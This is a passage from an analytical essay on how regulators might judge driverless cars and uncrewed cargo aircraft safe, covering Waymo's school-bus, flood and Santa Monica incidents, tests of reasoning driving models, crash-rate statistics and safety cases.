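The test with a hidden officer is based on a real collision. The Straits Times reports that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after one of its cars followed an officer's directions at a junction, then crashed once something blocked its view of the officer (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). A test in which the officer stayed visible would have missed this problem.

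Language researchers have used pairs like these for years. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to items in ten standard test sets, usually changing the right answer. Models that did well on the originals did up to 25 per cent worse on the edited versions, because some of their right answers had come from patterns that had little to do with meaning.

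In the Michigan results, Autoware hit no pedestrians who used a crosswalk but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere. This is close to a paired comparison, but the timing and distances also differed, so the painted lines may not account for all of the gap. It would be worth repeating the test with the same pedestrian at the same speed, with and without the paint.

Someone still has to think of the detail that matters in each pair, and the examiner needs a steady supply of new pairs because a developer who learns which ones are in the test can train on them. If a vehicle handles several hundred new pairs of many kinds, the most likely explanation is that it is responding to what the details mean for the people on the road, at least in the kinds of scene tested.

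### Noticing what is unfamiliar

No list will include everything, so an approver also needs to test whether the vehicle detects a strange scene and responds safely. One way to detect strangeness is to use the network's own probabilities, so that if the best label for an object gets only 40 per cent, the software treats the object as unknown. But networks can also give confident labels to things that look nothing like their training examples. Another way is to train several networks separately and compare their answers, which tend to agree on familiar scenes and differ on strange ones.

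Either method has to trade missed strange scenes against false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is strange, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these while raising a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes, it will catch 99 of the 100 strange ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. A taxi that stopped for every alarm would be useless and would hold up traffic. The developer will probably make the detector less sensitive, so an approver should ask for both error rates at the setting the cars use on the road.

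A test of detection alone can pass a vehicle that detects a hazard and drives on anyway. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car continued at a lower speed, according to Waymo's filing in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

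Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, kept them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In May, a sudden storm hit Atlanta before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. One passenger's taxi got stuck three times, once after entering the water at normal speed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

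Part of the trouble is sensing. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Georgia Tech researcher Glen Chou points out that these cars, like people, struggle to judge the depth of a puddle. But a driver who can't see how deep the water is can watch what happens to the cars ahead. Under a bridge, the passenger in Atlanta could see other cars getting through more easily in the left lane, where there was less water. The Waymo took the right lane and got stuck.

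On 18 November, several Waymos in San Francisco could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An examiner should therefore assess where a car stops as well as whether it stops.

### Driving models that give reasons

If a car could explain what it was doing, an approver might not have to infer so much from its behaviour. Several developers now build models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. They start from a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of text and images, hoping it has learned some of the general knowledge that drivers use in unfamiliar situations.

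For *EMMA* (2024), Waymo researchers adapted Google's Gemini model for driving, so that it takes in camera images and writes the car's future positions as text. Its planning improved by 6.7 per cent when the researchers had the model first describe the scene, the important objects and its driving decision. EMMA was a research model, but in December 2025 Waymo described a related system for its taxis, in which one network handles fast reactions and a language model trained with Gemini interprets rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead.

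Nvidia's Alpamayo line is aimed at other carmakers and researchers. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model produces a short text that states a driving decision and its cause, such as slowing down because a cyclist is merging. A second component then generates the car's path. Nvidia first trained the model on driving clips labelled with such explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward both sound reasoning and paths that matched the text. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only a path. Reinforcement learning improved the match between text and path by 37 per cent.

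Such models can do well on rare events. In 2025 Waymo released a test set of 4,021 short recordings of events that occur in less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. People rate possible paths out of 10, and a model scores well if it plans a path close to one they rated highly. An early version of the model in Rowe and colleagues' *Poutine* (2025) scored 8.12 on the validation recordings, almost the same as the paths of Waymo's expert drivers. But the recordings don't change in response to the model's plan, so the test can't show how other road users would have reacted or whether the model could have recovered from a mistake.

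A good path also doesn't show that the written reason produced it. A network can generate a sensible explanation and a sensible path from the same images without the explanation influencing the path. Nvidia's reward for matching text and path makes the two agree, but they would also agree if the text only described the path.

Researchers can test whether a driving model relies on its stated reasoning by altering or removing that reasoning and checking whether the planned path changes. Song and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without different parts of their input. Removing the written reasoning barely changed planning scores, but removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The researchers suspect that the reasoning is a by-product of training that contributes little to the plan. Xie and colleagues (2025),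 in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 vision-language models on questions about driving scenes and found that they often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing.

Those results don't cover every model, and a developer could build one whose path depends on the text. An approver can ask the developer to demonstrate this by replacing "the road is clear" with "a child is stepping out" and checking whether the car plans to brake. The developer can then put a child in the scene and check whether the text and the path both change. If editing the text doesn't change the path, the written reasons may still help engineers find faults, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the car understands.

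### The school bus record

Waymo's encounters with school buses have tested its cars' understanding in public for more than a year. American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off. Every state requires drivers to stop then, because children may run across the road and the bus may hide them.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus that had its lights flashing and its arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students who were getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of the incident, and describes the manoeuvre in its *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2025).

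Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, were recording similar passes. Waymo updated the software in all its affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Around then, Waymo's safety chief said the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)).

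Waymo explains the cause in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

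A driver would see that a school bus with its stop arm out has stopped on purpose and isn't about to move, and that the bus driver wants everyone else to stay put. In the remedy Waymo describes, the software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus. This deals with the consequence of misreading the bus, but Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether the cars still misread what the bus is about to do.

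Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin. In early December the school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," a district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 19 December a bus camera filmed a Waymo that slowed but apparently did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it (The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026)). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. In the latest, on 12 January, the car stopped and drove on only after a remote helper wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

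On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

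Both statements can be true. "Most" refers to a share of the incidents, and the period after the remedy is much longer than the roughly two months between the faulty software's wide release and the fix. Waymo was also driving more miles by then. A clean record since March is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation depends on a camera recording the car or an officer seeing it. The monthly rate of passes per encounter with a stopped bus would be much more informative than either statement.

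### How often people pass stopped buses

Human drivers are bad at this too. On one day in the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 school bus drivers counted 56,024 vehicles that passed them illegally, about 0.55 per bus. School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026) projects this to more than 38 million passes a year nationwide. When the Waymo in Austin passed its bus on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents but does not regulate.)

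Waymo had 24 school-bus violations in Austin, compared with more than 7,000 for all vehicles, or about one in 300. If the 7,000 cover a full year and Waymo's 24 only the first half of the school year, the share is nearer one in 150. Waymo did worse than the average driver if its cars made up a smaller share than that of the vehicles that met stopped buses, but nobody has published that figure. In School Transportation News' *Illegal school bus passing numbers indicate decrease still too many*, Michael Hout, a psychologist who studies illegal passing, complains of the same gap in the figures for human drivers, which don't count those who stopped.

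Waymo said in Education Week (2026) that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, they would have 40,000 encounters in 20 weeks of school. Austin and Atlanta together had recorded about 33 illegal passes by late January, or one in roughly 1,200 encounters. Human drivers pass illegally about once in 180 encounters if a school bus meets 100 vehicles a day while its lights are flashing, and about once in 900 if it meets 500. Waymo's cars may well have passed illegally less often than the average driver, even in their bad months. But this rough estimate is far from proof, because many buses have no cameras and some of Waymo's encounters may have been with buses that weren't loading.

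In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), the assistant chief of Austin's school police says that about 98 per cent of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not get a second one, while Waymo kept getting them. This comparison is a little unfair because Waymo's fleet meets far more buses than any one person does, so it has more chances to offend again. But a company can correct every car it owns in a few days, which nobody can do with human drivers, so we should expect Waymo's violations to drop sharply after a successful fix.

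### A missing concept or a software fault

An approver needs to know whether a run of failures comes from a single error or a missing capability, because the two call for different responses. If a car is equipped to handle stopped buses but one error gets in the way, the developer can correct the error and return the car to service. If nothing in the software connects a stopped bus with children who may run into the road, each correction will fix one form of the problem and leave the others. Autoware had one failure of each kind in the Michigan tests. The roundabout error needed a repair, whereas the car that gave way to traffic at a red light needed a capability its prediction software had never contained.

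The dates of incidents can help show whether a software fault caused them, because a fault introduced by a release should not cause trouble before it. Waymo says its cars began passing stopped school buses only after the August release, and dates the first known case to 22 September. But Atlanta's schools had reported passes since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). Waymo also ties only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of the 20 it had received in Austin by 1 December must have had some other cause.

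The failures also varied. Some cars stopped and then left, some slowed without stopping, and one relied on a wrong answer from a person, so there seem to have been several causes. We would expect this variety if the cars lacked a concept, but a handful of ordinary faults in the same season could also produce it. Waymo collected data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its cars had trouble telling whether a bus's lights were flashing, a problem that better training data could fix.

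The strongest evidence that the software had the concept of a loading school bus is the question the car sent to the helper on 12 January, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Software without that concept could not have produced the question. The cars evidently had the rule but, at least in the autumn of 2025, seem to have lacked the connection between the rule and its purpose, so the aim of not holding up traffic could outweigh the flashing lights.

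Paired scenes would test for that connection directly. The examiner could break the bus's lights and leave the arm extended, have a child drop a bag and turn back after the arm has folded in, or replace the bus with a church minibus letting children out on a busy road. No school bus rule covers the minibus, but a driver who knows what the rule is for would slow down and look for children. Waymo's cars may already do this, and the company could show it by publishing every result from scenes chosen by an outside examiner.

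NHTSA's query should add to the evidence, because the agency intends to identify what caused the incidents after the remedy. If the causes were hard-to-read lights and a helper's mistake, better recognition and better-trained helpers may be enough. If the cars recognised the signals and drove on anyway, for reasons unrelated to the August release, Waymo will have to find out what else its software prioritises over stopping for a school bus.

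## Setting a safety standard for driverless cars and showing that it is met

Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, but they may crash far less often than the people driving around them. Whether such a car is safe enough depends on the standard an approver holds it to. The approver then needs evidence that the car meets the standard, and for rare events such as deaths, collecting that evidence takes a very large number of miles of driving.

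### Four standards

The easiest standard to measure is that the cars crash less than the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A fleet that beats it will reduce injuries if it replaces ordinary driving. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that everyone who replied to the Law Commission's consultation on British rules agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much further the standard should go.

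Britain has chosen a higher standard. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making approved vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and making the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Ministers cannot approve any vehicle until the principles take effect. The government published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to the law firm CMS.

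Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because crash records aren't broken down by how carefully and competently people drive. Regulators instead describe the kind of driver they mean. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority has in mind someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). An engineer applying this standard identifies the ways the car could hurt someone and judges whether each remaining danger is acceptable, given what it would take to reduce it. A car that is safer than the average driver can still fail this standard if its maker knows of a serious fault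 and could cheaply fix it. UN News (2026) reports that the system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

A fleet can also improve safety overall while making it worse for some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and a driverless fleet doing the same driving would kill 30 and 25. The fleet would save 45 lives a year overall, but five more cyclists would die. One of the draft British principles is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The word "disproportionate" seems to allow a small increase. Elsewhere in the same paper, the UK government says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which rules out any increase.

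### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the street in front of an empty Waymo. The Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

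The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned the corner. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane, and the girl got out of the last one and crossed in front of it. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account of the video evidence, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

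Under the average-driver standard, this collision adds one minor injury to the fleet's total, and the fleet still passes if the total is low enough. Waymo also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

The result is less certain under the careful and competent standard, because it depends on when the comparison starts. Waymo starts its comparison when the girl comes into view. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon emeritus professor who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argues that a careful driver would already have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route.

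The speeds support Koopman. A car braking at a steady rate loses the same amount of squared speed over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo lost at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the limit in the stretch it had just left, it would have had only 15² = 225 to lose, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. This calculation is rough and assumes she would have run out at the same distance from the car.

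Waymo's established model of an attentive driver, NIEON, focuses on when the driver would react to a threat. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a more ambitious model, ReD ("reference driver"), which it says can also represent a driver who anticipates a threat and avoids it. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) compared this type of model with human drivers in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car at a junction fails to give way. They tuned the model on the first two and kept the same settings for the third, which is a fair test of whether it generalises. But none of the three situations involves a pedestrian, such as a child hidden by a queue of cars.

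The unreasonable-risk standard can be applied without a model of a human driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school had shown "appropriate caution", given that it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes about nine seconds longer. If slowing down that much would have removed most of the danger, it is hard to call the risk of driving at 17 mph reasonable.

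One collision can't show whether children as a group are worse off. Answering that requires injury rates for children near schools, but Waymo's published crash comparisons don't separate children from other pedestrians.

### What it takes to show that deaths are rare

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 million miles without a fatal crash, the true rate could still be as high as one per 10 million miles.

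In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet now covers the distance in about a year and a half, but in 2016 there was good reason to doubt that developers could ever prove their cars safe by driving them.

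However, Waymo's record includes at least one death. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a group of stopped cars at a San Francisco junction and killed a man. One of the stopped cars was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its Waymo Safety Impact page groups deaths with serious injuries, and the figures imply three crashes in that combined category by the end of June 2026. So the cars the page covers had been in one to three fatal crashes, unless there was another for which Waymo could not get the police report.

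Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide a human rate for comparison. They count 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, on roads other than freeways, in the urban areas where Waymo operated. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six in the distance Waymo has driven. (It is higher than Kalra and Paddock's rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars involves two drivers.)

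If Waymo's cars were no better than those drivers, they would have a 2 per cent chance of being in one fatal crash or none, a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer, and a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5 per cent, so the difference is significant with one fatal crash but not with two. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to show a significant difference in deaths.

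### Waymo's injury record

Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be estimated more precisely from the same number of miles. Over 271.3 million miles with no human driver, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or death, against a human benchmark of 0.21. The 0.01 is too heavily rounded to be much use, but Waymo also says that its rate is 94.82 per cent below the benchmark, which amounts to 55 fewer crashes. This implies that 58 crashes were expected and three happened. Based on the city figures, two appear to have been in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

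| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Three crashes is a small count, and luck could have made it smaller or larger. The exact 95 per cent Poisson interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. If the long-run average for this many miles were 8.77, the cars would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.62, they would have three or more equally rarely. Dividing both ends by 58 gives a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent, and even 85 per cent would be a very large improvement.

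Both the count for Waymo and the human benchmark include crashes that the vehicle did nothing to cause. Waymo's recent serious crashes seem to be mostly of this kind. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In July, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). The Machine Record also reports that in October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo. These accounts rely largely on Waymo's own reports to NHTSA.

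### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's researchers use police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo's rate includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human rate has to be calculated the same way. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, and the second figure is the one comparable to Waymo's.

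They also adjust for where in each city the cars drive. In a hypothetical city with six crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, people who do a fifth of their driving in the centre have an overall rate of 2.8. If Waymo does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is 4.8. The adjustment raises the benchmark by about 70 per cent in this example, so a critic should check it closely. Waymo publishes the local mileage and crash counts needed to do so.

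For the "any reported injury" row, the researchers raise the human figure again because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. They do not correct the human figures for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes. Waymo has to report all its crashes of these kinds, while some involving human drivers go unrecorded, so those two comparisons may understate its advantage.

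### Doubts about the comparison

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. Its researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals and made the data public, but stronger support comes from outsiders who used a different method and reached a similar answer. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles. They judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. In about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent below that of human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

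The outsiders still had to take the mileage from Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and the other companies don't publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates. We can infer very little about Tesla or Zoox from the evidence about Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

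Several features of Waymo's driving could make it look safer than it is. Nearly half of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted for Waymo were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. Waymo's cars may keep to slower streets, where crashes do less harm, and an adjustment by area would correct for only part of that. About half of the Waymos in those crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. But airbags can open in an empty car, and crashes in which one opened are down 82 per cent too. Night driving probably makes Waymo look less safe, because crash rates are higher late at night and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day.

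The benchmark covers only surface streets, so even a serious-injury count of zero would not be evidence that Waymo's cars are safe on freeways, where California has barred them since November.

Critics of the average-driver standard object that beating a group that includes drunk drivers is no great achievement. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than people have doesn't by itself make a car "safe". But the size of the difference matters. Even at the pessimistic end of Waymo's interval, a group of human drivers would need 85 per cent fewer serious crashes than average to match Waymo's cars. I would be surprised if ordinary careful drivers managed that, because careless drivers still run into them, but nobody has the mileage data to check.

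Insurance data provides a partial test of driverless cars' safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The rate of injury claims was 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for recent models with modern safety features.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software, and a new release can introduce a fault, as Waymo's did with school buses in August 2025. Judging each release separately would solve this, but by the rule of three, a release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash (3 ÷ 0.21 per million) just to show that it beats the average driver. Waymo's whole fleet takes roughly a month to drive that far, and the public would be sharing the road with the new software throughout.

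Insurers face a similar problem in new cities, where they have to set a price before a fleet has any local record. Jang takes a weighted average of each city's own crash rate and the rate across all cities. If a city's own rate is 2, the overall rate is 5, and the city's own rate gets a weight of 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8. In the four cities studied, the weight on the local rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. Jang also trained a model to measure how alike two cities are, but estimates that it would take about twelve cities to detect whether this improves the predictions. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so its record there is not evidence that a winter service in Minneapolis would be safe.

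The figures for particular groups are less certain than the totals. Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer cyclist crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues, who also counted crashes without injuries, found a cyclist crash rate 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Their figure rests on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62 per cent lower to almost four times as high, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's. Fifty million miles is too little driving to estimate the crash rate for cyclists precisely, and estimates for smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, will take far longer.

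### What one failure does to confidence

An approver usually has other evidence, such as test results, which Bayesian statistics can combine with the record of miles driven. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible crash rate, a set of probabilities called a prior, and then shifts them towards the rates that best fit the driving record. But few people could honestly give a probability for every possible rate.

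In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

Suppose average drivers are in two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and tests have left an assessor 50 per cent confident that a new car meets its target of 0.5 or lower. The car then drives 200 million miles without a fatal crash. The most pessimistic prior puts half the probability at a rate of exactly 0.5 and half just above 2. The chance of a clean record is e^(−1) = 0.37 at the first rate and e^(−4) = 0.018 at the second, so the assessor can be 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.018) = 95 per cent confident that the car has a lower fatal crash rate than average drivers.

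If the car has been in one fatal crash, the most pessimistic prior instead puts the favourable half at 0.02. A car that good would hardly ever be in a fatal crash, so the crash is strong evidence against the car being that good. The chance of exactly one fatal crash is 0.04 × e^(−0.04) = 0.038 for that car, and 4 × e^(−4) = 0.073 for one just worse than average. Confidence drops to 34 per cent, and the car needs about 180 million more miles without a fatal crash to bring confidence back to 95 per cent.

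These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the lower limit. If the assessor could justify a limit of 0.2 instead of 0.02, confidence would fall only to 79 per cent. With no lower limit, one crash would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of further miles would restore it.

The kind of failure also matters. A record of "one fatal crash" doesn't show whether the car had run a red light or was stationary at the time. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study this problem in a safety monitor, software that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind, but a less detailed log would give only the total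 of four. They find that an assessor who tries to use the less detailed log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. An approver should therefore ask for a description of each failure as well as the total.

### Few crashes and many broken rules

A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still keep breaking traffic rules, because most violations don't end in a crash. If one in 10,000 illegal passes of a stopped school bus injures a child, a fleet that makes 50 such passes a year will injure a child about once in 200 years, too rarely for the risk to show up in crash statistics.

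Waymo's largest gains come from avoiding injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. At the human rate, its cars would have been in 404 of these crashes, and they were in 15. A car that never gets drunk or looks at a phone can avoid hundreds of ordinary crashes and still respond wrongly to a police roadblock. Other people also make up for its mistakes, as the highway patrol officers did when they closed the gap in front of a Waymo during a traffic break.

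British law allows for this difference. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a vehicle to be capable of travelling both "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

Violations that cause no harm still deserve attention, partly because fleets grow. A fault expected to cause one injury every 200 years would cause one every two years in a fleet a hundred times as large. Violations also come to light much sooner than injuries, so the developer has a chance to fix the fault before anyone is hurt.

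### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines the crash record and the test results in one argument. It starts with a claim about a particular vehicle in a particular operating domain, such as "this software release poses no unreasonable risk on the surface streets of Phoenix". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the main claim. A reviewer then looks for anything that would undermine these claims.

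| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The cars crash less than people do in comparable places | Miles and crashes against a human benchmark | Most of the miles come from older software or other cities |
| They avoid collisions as well as a careful and competent driver | Simulated conflicts against a reference driver | The reference driver never slows down in advance |
| They recognise what is going on around them | Scenario examinations and new paired scenes | The same violation recurs after a fix |
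| They stay safe when a part fails | Engineers disable sensors, brakes and computers in tests | Two parts share a power supply |
| No group of road users is worse off | Injury rates for each group | Too few events to tell |
| The new release is no worse than the last | Reruns of old tests, then a small deployment | The tests don't cover what changed |

The engineering standard ISO 26262 covers parts and software that malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but meet situations the design can't handle. The Waymo that detected floodwater and slowed without stopping had the second kind of problem.

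The tests matter most before launch, when the cars have driven few miles. The UK government decided against a numerical crash target partly for this reason. No company runs driverless cars at scale in Britain, and crash figures would be available only after ministers had made their decision. The draft principles instead describe behaviour that an examiner can test, such as anticipating hazards and following instructions from the emergency services. The government believes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer overall. That is plausible, but it still needs to be confirmed with crash data, because a vehicle can pass every behavioural test and then crash in a way no human driver would.

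Waymo uses its crash record in much the same way. It judges each software release against its own criteria before launch, then uses the later crash figures to check whether that process works. In Bayesian terms, the tests justify the assessor's starting confidence, and the crash record from later driving raises or lowers it. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent should be able to cite the tests that support that figure.

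A safety case also helps to identify which claims a crash weakens. The Santa Monica collision barely affects the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but it greatly weakens the claim that they drive like a careful and competent person near a school. Another hundred million miles on ordinary streets would not restore support for that second claim. Waymo would need to show how fast its cars now drive past a line of parents dropping off their children.

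## Replacing the pilot of a cargo aircraft that flies around the clock

Waymo's safety case can draw on more than 300 million driverless miles, but no uncrewed cargo aircraft has a comparable record. Most autonomous cargo flights so far have been tests, often with a pilot aboard who could take over. Whoever approves one therefore has to examine the design much more closely, starting with what will do each part of the pilot's job.

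### One flight, task by task

If Reliable Robotics wins approval for its planned route from Albuquerque to Durango, a Caravan full of parcels could leave at two in the morning with an empty cockpit.

People still prepare the aircraft. Ground staff weigh the parcels and tie them down, because a Caravan with too much weight at the back can become uncontrollable. Somebody also walks round the aircraft looking for ice, leaks and damage. The pilot used to do this inspection, and had a strong reason to be thorough because their own life depended on it.

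The remote pilot gets the controller's permission to taxi, and the autopilot follows a stored map of the taxiways. The map doesn't show a fuel truck left in the way, so a sensor or a person watching a camera has to detect it.

During the take-off run, the autopilot compares the engine readings and acceleration with the expected values, and brakes if they don't match. It can probably do this faster than a person. But a pilot would also stop for a loud bang or a coyote on the runway, and the autopilot can respond to those only if engineers have equipped it to detect them.

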